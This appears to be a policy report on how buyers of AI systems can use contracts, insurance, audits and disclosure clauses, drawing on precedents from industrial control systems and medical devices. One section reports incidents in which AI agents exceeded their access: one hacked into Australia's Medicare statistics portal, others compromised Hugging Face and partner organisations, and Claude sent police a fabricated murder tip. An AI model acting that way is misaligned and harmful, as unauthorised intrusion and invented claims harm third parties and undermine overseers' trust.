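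The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines standards, audits and insurance (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs insured its AI voice agents after they went through AIUC's certification, which involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million per customer, which in principle would be enough for the switching accident. But it also writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, so it has a commercial interest in its customers passing.

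These tests could improve an integrator's product, but they give insurers little influence over frontier models. According to CSIS, a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that insurers can't properly evaluate frontier models because developers restrict access to some of them and many score near the maximum on public benchmarks.

Insurers have a mixed record as safety regulators. Car insurers developed crash-test standards that influenced how manufacturers build cars. Cyber insurers did much less to improve security. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that those insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements were shallow and poorly enforced.

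### What the court cases show

The most useful recent case on liability caps involves ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused an outage that disrupted travel for 1.4 million Delta passengers. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that Delta puts the cost at $550 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the single-digit millions. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* explains that CrowdStrike relies on a liability cap and an exclusion of consequential damages in the companies' contract.

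In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence. If Delta proved it, the claim would override the cap, according to lawyers quoted by TechTarget. The judge pointed to Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error (AirlineGeeks, *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*). The ruling didn't decide whether Delta was right, but it gives software companies a reason to test updates, since a company that skips an obvious test could lose the protection of its cap. Gross negligence would be harder to prove against an AI developer that had tested its model extensively and missed a rare fault.

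Disputes with AI vendors have produced less guidance. In July 2026 a California business owner sued OpenAI, alleging that it misrepresented ChatGPT's ability to give reliable business and legal advice (Daily Journal, *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, 2026). If the case reaches a judgment, it could help show when marketing claims about AI become enforceable.

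The same month, CommonSpirit Health (2026), a Catholic hospital system, announced that it had settled a lawsuit with the healthcare technology company Innovaccer and would keep working with it. *Health System Says AI Co. Botched $32M Software Project* (Ferrarin, 2026) probably describes the same $32 million dispute. If so, the hospital system complained that the vendor had failed to deliver a unified data platform, not that an AI model had given wrong answers.

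In a better-known case, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. The case shows that a business using a chatbot can be liable to its own customers, but not that it can recover the money from its vendor. None of these cases involved a buyer recovering money from an AI vendor for faulty output, though arbitration and confidential settlements may have kept such recoveries private.

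### How much should the developer pay for?

Supporters of stronger liability terms can point out that only the developer can retrain its model, while customers bear nearly all the cost of the model's mistakes. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must. CSIS takes the proposal seriously but notes that a nuclear accident happens at one known site, whereas a fault in a model could cause losses at thousands of businesses.

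Vendors reply that they can't control how customers use outputs. The developer of the model behind the switching-order assistant has never seen the utility's network and doesn't know whether the engineers read the drafts. It also sells the same model to students and advertising agencies, at prices that don't include the risk of a $40 million accident. These are good reasons not to make the developer pay for every faulty switching order, but they hardly excuse releasing an update without running the tests it had agreed to, or hiding a fault it knew about.

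A higher cap could apply only to failures of that kind. For example, the developer might agree to test each new version on a set of switching jobs before release, and accept liability of up to $5 million for accidents that follow if it skips the test. It could avoid that liability by running the test, so it would have less reason to refuse this clause than a general promise of accuracy. The utility would still bear most of the cost of any error the test missed.

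## Can a contract make vendors disclose what they know?

A contract can usually get a buyer the records of its own use of a product, because the vendor has them and the buyer can check whether they are complete. A contract is much less effective at getting a developer to disclose what it knows about its model. The integrator that signs the contract may not have that information, and the buyer can rarely tell when the integrator or the developer has left something out.

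| Information | Who holds it | Clause that would obtain it | How to check for a false or empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results, limits and components, before purchase | Developer for the model, integrator for the product | Written answers, attached to the contract as warranties | Repeat some of the tests on the buyer's own cases |
| Model changes | Developer, cloud provider and integrator, each for its own part | Advance notice, and a version number on every output | Run the same jobs regularly and look for unexplained differences |
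| Incidents | Whoever noticed, often the developer or another customer | Notice within a fixed time, and a signed quarterly statement that lists all incidents or confirms there were none | Compare notes with other customers |
| Records of what the system did | Integrator, cloud provider and developer | Automatic copies of the logs for the buyer | Pick past outputs at random and try to reconstruct them |

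### What vendors disclose when governments ask

The best evidence on disclosure before purchase comes from US local government. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that share tools for governing AI, publishes a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and spent about 20 hours interviewing nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit.

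Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got top marks for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data, including one that disclosed only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of them mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others gave a figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test, and none had used a public dataset. Several vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time spent writing reports.

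The vendors had understandable reasons for writing so little. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed FactSheets, so many vendors treated theirs as an advertisement. They worried that competitors could get their answers through public-records requests, and they regarded their prompts and fine-tuning methods as trade secrets. Some didn't know the answers because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4, and the developer hadn't told them what the training data was.

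A contract could solve some of these problems, though it can't make an integrator disclose something it doesn't know. The FactSheets were voluntary, whereas a buyer can refuse to sign until it gets a proper answer. The buyer can require the vendor to name the test data, the measure and the result for every performance claim. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) recommends making a fact sheet a condition of the original contract and each renewal, with an update whenever the vendor retrains the model. A private hospital can promise to keep the answers confidential, which a public hospital or a city-owned utility may be unable to do.

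Some vendors suggested adding standard entries to the form for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". If developers wrote one good account of each model, every integrator and all of their customers could use it. Developers already publish system cards, but a hospital would also want to know how often the model leaves allergies out of summaries. If enough integrators asked for that figure, a developer that didn't have it might run the test.

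The study can't show how likely that is. None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees, and a voluntary form reveals little about what OpenAI or Epic would disclose to win a large contract.

A buyer can at least check some of the answers it gets. If an integrator claims 90% accuracy, a hospital could test the product on 100 of its own cases. If the claim held for those cases, the product would get 80 or fewer right in only about one in 500 tests. A score of 75 would justify asking for the original test data, though it wouldn't prove that the integrator had lied, because the hospital's cases might be harder.

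### What a buyer can learn from outputs alone

Buyers that can't examine a model can still study its outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps a college that uses an early warning system to predict which students are likely to drop out. They write that vendor contracts generally prohibit colleges from examining or modifying the model. A college that finds the predictions unfair can do little except adjust them afterwards.

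The researchers applied six such adjustments to a research version of an early warning system, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The adjustments moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. A college's fairness scores could therefore improve while the students it overlooks are no better off.

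McConvey and colleagues simulated the limits a contract would impose rather than analysing real contracts, so their study is better evidence of what those limits do than of how common they are. Their conclusion that colleges couldn't detect the failure that favoured the better-off groups seems too pessimistic, because they detected it themselves from the predictions, the students' groups and the students' later outcomes. A college with good records could do the same, though it would still need the vendor's help to find the cause.

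A hospital could similarly discover that AI-drafted notes leave out more allergies for patients who speak through an interpreter, but it could not tell whether the speech recognition or the language model was responsible. The hospital should therefore ask for all raw outputs, the right to run its own tests, and a duty on the integrator to investigate any problem those tests reveal.

### Noticing an unannounced update

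The hospital council's template calls for 30 days' notice of changes, but an integrator can give notice only of changes it knows about, so the developer or cloud provider has to warn the integrator before changing the model. A carefully written contract would require every output to carry a version number that identifies both the model and the integrator's instructions to it.

The invented utility's regular check on old switching jobs could also reveal unannounced changes, if it ran the same 200 jobs every week. Language models usually involve some randomness, so some drafts will differ from week to week even if nobody has changed anything. Suppose an average of 10 drafts (5%) normally differ, and an unannounced update raises that to 30 (15%). If the utility investigated whenever 20 or more differed, it would notice the update in the first week about 98% of the time, and would have a false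 alarm roughly once in seven years.

This check takes little effort because software can compare the drafts. It shows that something changed, but not whether the new drafts are worse or which company made the change. An engineer would have to read the drafts that differ, and the integrator would have to explain them.

### Two incidents that took months to report

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. It describes how an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026, after failing to get non-public data from another agency. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, following a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which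 runs Medicare, on 10 September. It told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A clause requiring notice within 48 hours of discovery would have removed nearly all of the reporting delay, but it would not have sped up discovery. EEI's utility template gives vendors 30 days to disclose a security vulnerability, so a similar deadline might not have shortened either delay.

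OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't notice the message for almost 36 hours. A contract can name somebody to phone instead, which might matter a great deal to a control room. In this case, it would have saved a day and a half out of almost three months. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email, and a contract with OpenAI could have done little to prevent that delay. OpenAI later admitted its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

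Anthropic had a similar problem in July, when Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Claude wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model was running a test on randomly selected websites. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

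Neither agency was acting as a customer in these incidents. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, and Claude reached the police site by chance. Even if both had been paying customers, an ordinary notice clause would have covered the product they bought but probably not a separate experiment.

*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, describes two disclosures from July 2026. OpenAI reported that an agent had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that Claude had compromised three organisations from a partner's test environment. The article also discusses criminal and privacy law, which an organisation has to rely on if it has no contract with the vendor.

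A utility that does buy from the developer could ask for a broader clause. It would require the developer to tell the utility within 48 hours of discovering that any of its models had entered the utility's systems without permission, including during training or testing. A responsible developer would want to do this anyway, so it has little reason to refuse. The clause could also cover serious incidents elsewhere that involve the model the utility uses. For example, a hospital that runs agents on Claude would want to know that Claude had sent the police an invented tip, because the hospital's agents could also invent information in a patient's record.

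A duty to report known incidents gives the vendor a reason not to look for them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs. If every discovery led to a large penalty, a developer might do fewer of these reviews. The contract should therefore require regular reviews and penalise late reporting, but not penalise the discovery of an incident.

Incidents that a vendor conceals are the hardest to detect. A signed quarterly statement helps a little, because an executive may hesitate to sign a false one. Buyers could also test the system themselves. If the integrator must tell all customers about serious faults, a hospital that reports one can later ask another hospital whether it was notified.

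### Could anyone reconstruct a bad switching order?

After an accident, the utility would need to know which network drawings the assistant had read, which version of the model drafted the order and what the engineer changed. It might not have this information. A lawyer at Epstein Becker Green warns hospitals that developers often hold the logs and performance data needed to explain a failure.

The evidence for utilities is thinner. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, but that was an opinion, and no survey seems to have measured how many could. Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI in the industry. An integrator that supplies good records may therefore sell more, which makes this one of the easier clauses to negotiate.

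Poor oversight of AI tools is common outside utilities too. *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports that three-quarters of organisations say they don't fully oversee the user accounts of AI agents and other AI tools. If an agent shares an employee's login, the log may not show which of them opened a file.

Besides the question and the answer, the utility's log should include the documents the assistant retrieved, the integrator's instructions, the model version, the draft and the engineer's edits. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains that AI systems are hard to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies, and because models can respond differently to the same input. Even at one megabyte per order, a year's records for 50,000 orders would take up only 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary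 laptop.

The buyer should keep its own copy of the system's records. Many hospitals don't want developers to retain patient data, but a developer that deletes the data can't produce it after an accident. An integrator might also close down, or delete its logs before anyone notices a fault. If the system copies each record to the buyer immediately, nobody can later alter the evidence unnoticed.

The utility could test the records before it needs them by choosing ten past orders at random every quarter and asking the integrator to reconstruct how the assistant produced each one. If the integrator can't identify the drawing behind an order from last month, it won't be able to do so after an accident either.

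Complete logs could show whether a model that reversed two steps had received the correct drawing, which would help to decide whether the developer or the integrator should pay. They still wouldn't show why the model reversed the steps.

### Secrets, and buyers who can't compare notes

Vendors can use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public has good reason to want. Kim and Kesari describe an Idaho agency that refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits because it was supposedly a vendor's trade secret. In Arkansas, the state couldn't explain the details of a model it used to determine Medicaid benefits.

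The vendors in the FactSheet study had good reason to keep their methods secret, since a competitor could copy a good set of prompts. But a rival would learn very little from test results, such as the fact that a product leaves an allergy out of one note in 500. A contract can let the integrator keep its methods secret and still require it to report how often its product fails. An independent auditor could examine more sensitive material, such as training data, in confidence and give the buyer only the conclusions.

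Confidentiality makes vendors more willing to be frank, but it can prevent buyers from warning one another. Suppose a fault affects one switching order in 50,000. The invented utility would see it about once a year and might dismiss it as a fluke. Twenty similar utilities that pooled their records would see it about 20 times a year and could recognise a pattern. If each had promised to keep the product's faults secret, only the integrator and perhaps the developer could notice it.

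Buyers should ask for an exception to confidentiality terms that lets them share faults, test results and incidents with other customers. The vendor could still keep its methods and prices confidential. Kuehnert and colleagues similarly suggest that governments share their purchasing experiences. Vendors may resist, because a customer's account of a fault could be wrong and cost them sales. Giving the vendor a week to respond before the customer circulates a report would partly address that objection.

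### Audit rights without auditors

An audit right lets a buyer inspect a vendor's records or systems, or send someone else to do it. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida, and found that 5.3% dealt with transparency, a category that includes audit rights and reporting duties. That is about 200 provisions, slightly less than one per contract, though the average doesn't show how many contracts had none. The low percentage also doesn't prove that the contracts were weak, since one well-written audit clause might be enough.

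Buyers also have to use the rights they get. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. Kim and Kesari put its false-positive rate at 93% and argue that independent audits or similar clauses could have exposed the problem. They may be right, but the state could have found it without an audit clause by checking a small sample of cases. At that error rate, an official who carefully reviewed 20 accusations would have found about 19 false.

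Many buyers lack the expertise for anything more technical. Vendors and agencies in the FactSheet study acknowledged this. Agencies often relied on security certificates such as SOC 2 because they had no equivalent for a model's behaviour. A small hospital with a broad right to "audit the AI system" may have nobody who knows what to ask for.

Such a hospital could hire an outside auditor or share one with other hospitals. It could also focus on the riskiest products, as the city of San José does. The city approves low-risk purchases quickly but requires vendors of high-risk systems to complete a FactSheet, which its cybersecurity and privacy teams review.

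A few regular deliveries would probably be more useful to the invented utility than a general right to inspect. The integrator could send a list of errors and model versions every month and reconstruct the ten randomly chosen orders every quarter. The utility's engineers already know what a correct switching order looks like, so they could check all of this without knowing much about how the model works.

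## Did procurement standards make industrial control systems more secure?

Procurement standards got control-system vendors to document and audit their security practices, and gave buyers tests they could write into a contract. There is much less evidence that the standards made the equipment itself secure. In 2022, sixteen years after work on the first model clauses began, researchers reported basic flaws in all 45 product families they examined, about three-quarters of which had security certificates.

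Industrial control systems make up much of a utility's operational technology. They are a useful precedent for AI because utilities and other industrial companies couldn't build these products themselves and have long tried to change them through purchase contracts.

### The first model clauses

In March 2006, Idaho National Laboratory, New York State's chief information security officer, the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began work on common security wording for buyers to use in contracts. According to DHS's *Cyber Security Procurement Language*, the workgroup grew to include 242 public and private organisations, and more than 20 vendors helped review the text. DHS called the result a "tool kit" and stressed that it wasn't a standard, so nobody had to use it.

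Most topics come with contract wording, a test at the vendor's factory, a second test at the buyer's site, and guidance on maintenance. One clause, for example, covers unneeded software, because attackers can break in through programs that nobody uses and nobody is likely to be watching.

| Stage | What the vendor does |
|---|---|
| Contract text | Lists every network service and port the system needs, with reasons, and removes everything else, including games, chat programs and unused compilers |
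| Factory acceptance test | Scans ports 1 to 65535 on each device while the system simulates normal operation, and checks the results against the list |
| Site acceptance test | Compares new scans with the list after installation, and scans again before the system goes live |
| Maintenance | Ideally reruns the relevant factory tests before delivering each upgrade |

A port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts network connections. If the vendor lists 12 ports and a scan finds 14 open, the vendor has to justify or close the two unlisted ports before the buyer accepts the system. The test is conclusive because a scanner can try every port. No tester can try every input to a frontier model, because the variety of possible inputs is unlimited.

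Scanning a control system that is already in use often disrupts it, so the acceptance tests may be the buyer's last chance to scan it safely.

But a port scan doesn't show whether the services the buyer needs are secure. A controller could pass with one open port and still accept commands from anyone who connects to that port. Such flaws turned out to be common.

### Shell makes it a condition of sale

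Large oil and chemical companies went further by making security a condition of purchase. They worked through WIB, an international association of companies that use industrial instruments. Control Global's *New cybersecurity standard for process control industries issued* (2010) lists Shell, BP, Saudi Aramco, Dow and DuPont among the leaders. Shell required all its process-control vendors to conform to the standard from 1 January 2011.

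The requirements in WIB's *Process Control Domain* (2010) cover 35 areas, including passwords, patches, remote access and staff training. A sample purchase clause requires the vendor to provide an Achilles Practices Certificate at no cost to the buyer. Wurldtech, a Canadian security company, issued the certificates at bronze, silver and gold levels. The clause sets bronze as the minimum and silver as the preferred level.

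A shared certificate saves buyers and vendors a lot of work. If 30 buyers each audited the same ten vendors, they would need 300 audits. If all the buyers accepted the same certificate, ten would be enough.

Several large vendors obtained the certificate. Wurldtech announced Yokogawa's in October 2012 (Wurldtech, 2012) and one for Siemens' smart grid division two weeks later. Emerson's DeltaV, a control system for industrial plants, had passed by April 2013, according to Chemical Processing's *Emerson Receives Certification for Process Systems Cyber Security* (2013). Wurldtech (2013) announced the certification of Siemens' PCS 7 system that December. The power company Electrabel also used the WIB requirements in its undated supplier terms, which require control-system vendors to fill in a compliance matrix.

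These certificates are the best evidence that buyers changed what vendors did. The buyers wrote the requirements and asked for the certificate, and within three years some of the industry's largest vendors had it. However, the certificate mainly covered how a vendor developed, installed and supported its systems, and a vendor with good procedures can still sell a controller with a badly designed login.

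The certification process also had critics. Dale Peterson (2010), whose company Digital Bond advises on control-system security, judged WIB's second version "dramatically better" than its first, but six days later was much less positive about the certificates. A pre-release spreadsheet showed that for almost every requirement, vendors only had to supply a statement from one of their own senior managers. WIB had also made Wurldtech, which had helped Shell develop the requirements, the first certifier without openly considering anyone else. The process may have become stricter later, since Chemical Processing described annual audits in 2013.

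Another Achilles certificate, launched by Wurldtech in 2007, tested whether a device kept working when it received faulty network traffic. Many buyers already required it, according to the company's announcement in Control Design, *Wurldtech Security Technologies Announces 12th Industrial Control System to Be Achilles–Certified*. Dale Peterson (2008) found a note at the bottom of the certification page for Honeywell's C300 explaining that the controller had passed with a separate Honeywell firewall in place. A buyer who asked only for the certificate could have installed the controller without the firewall, a setup the certificate didn't cover.

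### From a buyers' list to an international standard

WIB also took its requirements to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes technical standards. The result was IEC 62443-2-4, which sets security requirements for companies that install and maintain control systems. IEC (2017) acknowledges that its committee developed the standard with WIB. The first edition came out on 30 June 2015 (IEC, 2015), and IEC (2023) lists a newer one. By March 2016 the Achilles Practices Certificate was based on the international standard, and Emerson (2016) announced that DeltaV was the first system to renew its certificate.

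Shell's purchasing condition therefore became part of an international standard in less than five years. A few large buyers of AI could likewise write requirements, try them in their own contracts and then give them to a standards body, so that smaller buyers could cite them too.

The IEC standard lets industries select the requirements that suit them, and IEC doesn't check whether anyone conforms. A contract that cites the standard therefore has to specify which requirements apply and who will verify them.

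### The electricity industry

The Energy Sector Control Systems Working Group (2014) prepared a successor to the DHS text for the energy sector, with Department of Energy funding. It worked with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the consultancy Energetics, and Duke Energy and EEI were among the collaborators.

Joe Weiss, an engineer who has long criticised control-system security, reviewed the US Department of Energy's procurement language in *DOE Cyber Security Procurement Language* (Control Global, 2014). He thought it dealt well with communication networks and ordinary IT but did little about sensors and actuators, the parts that measure and move physical equipment. The omission is serious because even a well-protected control computer can issue a dangerous command if a sensor sends it a false pressure reading.

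The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory rules for the grid, has enforced a supply-chain standard called CIP-013 in the United States since October 2020. It requires operators of the more important grid control systems to have a plan for managing security risks in their purchases. The plan must cover six subjects, including how vendors will report incidents, disclose known vulnerabilities and let the utility verify that software is genuine.

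CIP-013 puts duties on utilities because US grid regulators have no authority over the utilities' vendors. It expressly does not cover the actual terms of purchase contracts or whether vendors keep to them. According to EEI's template, a utility can comply under the standard's rationale without getting the terms it asked for.

That is fair to a small utility whose only realistic supplier refuses to negotiate, but it removes much of the pressure on the supplier.

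The regulators' audits also cannot show whether vendors' products improved, because they examine utilities' plans and records. In September 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission proposed stronger supply-chain rules, partly because audits had found gaps in how utilities assessed and responded to the risks they identified. It ordered changes a year later.

The most recent government advice to buyers is *Secure by Demand*, which CISA and its partners published in January 2025. This voluntary guidance gives operators 12 things to look for when they choose control equipment, such as secure default settings, strong authentication, built-in logging and a proper process for handling vulnerabilities. DHS had covered passwords, logs and patches in its model clauses more than 15 years earlier, so the agencies evidently thought buyers still couldn't take these features for granted.

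### What buyers wrote in their specifications

Model security clauses have no effect if buyers leave them out of their specifications. In Control Global's *Lack of adequate cyber security in DCS and SCADA procurement specifications*, Weiss describes several real specifications for the control systems that run whole plants. The vendors that responded didn't include security. The buyers later had cyber incidents, some worse than others, and the systems' logging could neither identify nor record them.

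Weiss looked at only a few specifications and didn't name the buyers, so this doesn't show how common the problem was. It does suggest why a document produced with 242 organisations might have had little effect. A vendor bidding for a contract has little reason to add security features the customer hasn't requested, especially if they raise the price.

### Certified products with basic flaws

The strongest evidence against the certificates comes from OT:ICEFALL, a research project by the security company Forescout. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) examined 45 product families from ten major vendors. The researchers recorded the products' network traffic, analysed their software and checked the findings by experiment or with the vendors. They found at least one vulnerability they considered trivial in every product family.

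Many of the flaws were in basic design. Only 51% of the devices had any authentication for updates to their firmware (built-in software), and 78% didn't use cryptographic signatures to check that an update was genuine. An attacker who reached such a device might be able to replace its software.

The published totals differ mainly because the project kept growing. Forescout first announced 56 vulnerabilities from ten vendors in June 2022, and CISA (2022) issued matching advisories. Wetzels and colleagues count 53 with official vulnerability numbers. The final total in Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* is 61, from 13 vendors.

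The most quoted figure is that 74% of the products had a security certificate. It covers four kinds of certificate for products and systems, including Wurldtech's older test of network traffic. The researchers left out the Achilles Practices Certificate that WIB's members had asked for, so the 74% doesn't directly measure how well WIB's scheme worked.

DeltaV, however, had the practices certificate in 2013 and 2016 and is also among the products with ICEFALL vulnerabilities. Wetzels and Hassanien (2023) report in *Concluding OT:ICEFALL* that DeltaV controllers contained hard-coded credentials, meaning logins built into the product. A similar flaw had come to light elsewhere in the system in 2014. WIB's requirements covered default passwords and accounts, but the yearly audits apparently didn't lead Emerson to find and remove all the built-in logins.

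Wetzels and colleagues explain that certified products can have such obvious flaws because certifiers often confirm that a security feature exists without trying to get around it. In older versions of Siemens' WinCC OA control software, for example, the operator's own computer checked the password by default. A tester who typed a wrong password would have seen the system reject it, but an attacker could skip the check by connecting directly to the server. Certifiers may also leave out a vendor's private protocols because working out how they operate would take a long time.

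Vague definitions make this worse. The IEC 62443 series defines its security levels by the attacker's abilities, in terms such as "moderate resources" and "sophisticated means". The researchers imagine a teenager with a few free weeks, some free software and a basic knowledge of Modbus, a common control protocol. They think she could break most vendors' proprietary additions to Modbus, but they can't tell which level of attacker she is.

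These findings don't prove that procurement had no effect. Wetzels and colleagues chose products already common in plants run by Forescout's customers. DHS put the life of a control system at 15 to 30 years, so if buyers had started demanding better security in January 2011 and replaced their equipment at a steady rate, they would have replaced only about 40% to 75% of it by mid-2022. The researchers also didn't compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, which might have been worse.

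Forescout sells tools that monitor this kind of equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Vendors also continued to dispute more than ten of the findings. But neither point easily explains away a trivial flaw in every product family.

### How quickly vendors disclosed and fixed the flaws

Forescout told the vendors about the first vulnerabilities on 10 March 2022 and announced most of them on 21 June. On average, vendors published their security advisories 75 days after the announcement, compared with slightly over 100 days in an earlier Forescout project on networking software. The shorter average may be a sign of progress, but the two projects involved different products and vendors.

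Two late advisories from Schneider Electric, at 203 and 322 days, raised the average. The median in Wetzels and Hassanien's list is 35 days. The list leaves out Emerson's Ovation, a control system that still had no advisory a year after the announcement.

The listed advisories all came out at least 103 days after the vendors learned of the flaws. If a utility's contract had required disclosure within 30 days, as EEI's template does, the vendors would have had to warn the utility privately or break the contract. Vendors and researchers often keep flaws secret while the vendor prepares a fix, so that attackers can't use them first. A utility that wants early warning should therefore expect to keep it confidential.

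An advisory can also come long before a patch. Schneider Electric patched one type of controller 83 days after publishing its advisory. Some patches were incomplete, including one for a faulty login on Schneider's controllers that attackers could still get around. A contract that only sets a deadline for patches could encourage hasty ones. It would be better to require the vendor to show that the original attack and close variations no longer work.

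Default settings also matter. Schneider Electric responded to a flaw in its power meters by adding an encrypted connection, but left it off by default. A buyer could have required encryption to be on at delivery and checked this in an acceptance test within minutes.

### Where things stood in 2025 and 2026

Newer products have better security features, but a lot of old equipment remains in use. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) used an internet scanning service to find 68,243 control devices that anyone online could reach, although a few were decoys set up by security researchers. Siemens introduced encryption and authentication for newer controllers in 2014 but couldn't add them to its older S7-300 models, which were still common in the scan.

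Owners often don't install the fixes that vendors provide. About 1,200 Rockwell Automation controllers still had a flaw, made public in January 2018, that could let an attacker run programs on them. The researchers suggest that owners fear downtime or worry that a patch will disrupt a working plant. Vendors are also partly to blame. Rockwell fixed another flaw in 2021 but still let customers download firmware that contained it.

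Companies that leave controllers open to the internet are probably less careful than most, so these figures shouldn't be applied to every plant. Rodda and Mavroudis conclude that manufacturers are beginning to build in more security, but old devices will keep many owners exposed for years. No study seems to have repeated ICEFALL's detailed inspection on controllers sold in 2025 or 2026, so it isn't clear how much more secure new products are.

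Frontier models differ from controllers in this respect because most customers share centrally hosted versions, which developers retire much sooner than 15 years after release. A correction that buyers persuaded a developer to make could reach nearly all of its customers within months, but so could a harmful change.

### Buyers, regulators or attackers?

Vendors faced other pressures besides purchasing in these years. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges through their Siemens controllers. US grid rules were getting stricter, and independent researchers were publishing attacks on one product after another. The order of events gives some idea of which pressure led to which change.

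| Change | What came before it | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Large vendors obtain practices certificates, 2012–2013 | WIB's sample clause, Shell's deadline and Stuxnet | Buyers, helped by alarm over Stuxnet |
| Siemens adds encryption and authentication to newer controllers, 2014 | Stuxnet and published research on Siemens controllers | Attacks and research |
| US utilities adopt supply-chain security plans, 2020 | CIP-013 | Regulation |
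| Schneider Electric adds an encrypted connection to power meters, by 2023 | Forescout's report of the flaw | Research |

Stuxnet can't have prompted the WIB project, because WIB's members had already spent two years on it by November 2010. But WIB mentioned the attack when it announced the requirements. Stuxnet may also have made vendors less likely to resist Shell's deadline, which was less than two months away, because they had just seen what an attack on a controller could do.

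Regulation and purchasing are harder to separate in the electricity industry. DHS's clause on unneeded software cites a NERC rule about ports and services. That rule applied to utilities, but a utility could comply more easily if its vendor delivered equipment with the extra ports already closed. In such cases, regulation gave the utility a reason to write the requirement into its contract with the vendor.

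Buyers were the main cause of only one change in the table, the one in vendors' procedures. The two changes to products followed attacks or research. Buyers may still have contributed indirectly, since a vendor that had trained staff and set up a patching process to get a certificate could respond faster when researchers reported a flaw. None of the available evidence measures that effect.

### What seems to have helped

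The clauses that worked best on paper were those an engineer could test. Two engineers who scan the same controller should find the same open ports, but two auditors could easily disagree about whether it resists "sophisticated means". Buyers of AI can also write some testable requirements, such as a test of the automatic check that blocks dangerous switching orders.

Joint action by buyers also made a difference. DHS's workgroup was much larger than the group behind WIB's requirements, but its members agreed only on wording that each could use or ignore. Shell and its partners in the WIB group agreed on a requirement, and Shell announced when it would start insisting on it. Vendors could then pay for one certificate knowing that several large customers wanted it.

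Third-party certification helped those demands spread, because a buyer without security experts could ask for a certificate. But the certificate was much less reliable as proof that a product was secure. To show that, the certifier has to attack the product as well as read the vendor's documents, and needs enough access to examine the vendor's private protocols. The certificate should also state prominently which version the certifier tested and with what extra protection, such as a firewall.

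An AI developer could similarly earn a certificate for careful training and release procedures while its latest model left allergies out of patients' notes. A hospital or utility should therefore ask for the testers' report along with the certificate. The report should describe what the testers tried to make the model do wrong, how often they succeeded, and whether they tested the version the buyer will use.

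## Did hospital purchasing make medical devices more secure?

Hospitals had been asking medical device makers about security for almost twenty years when US law began requiring the makers to answer. The hospitals' requests led to a standard disclosure form, thorough testing by a few large buyers and a model contract that makers helped to write. There is little evidence that any of this made the average infusion pump or scanner harder to attack.

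Hospitals were in much the same position as the utilities that bought control systems, except that medical device makers have their own regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a device off the market, and since 2023 it has been able to do so because a maker's application lacks security information.

### The form that makers fill in

The Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security (MDS2) is a questionnaire in which a maker describes a device's security features. According to Lyder, representatives of makers, healthcare providers and regulators drafted it and released it in 2004. Cynerio's *MDS2 Forms* explains that makers answer questions such as whether the device stores patients' data, logs users off automatically or has default passwords that the hospital can change.

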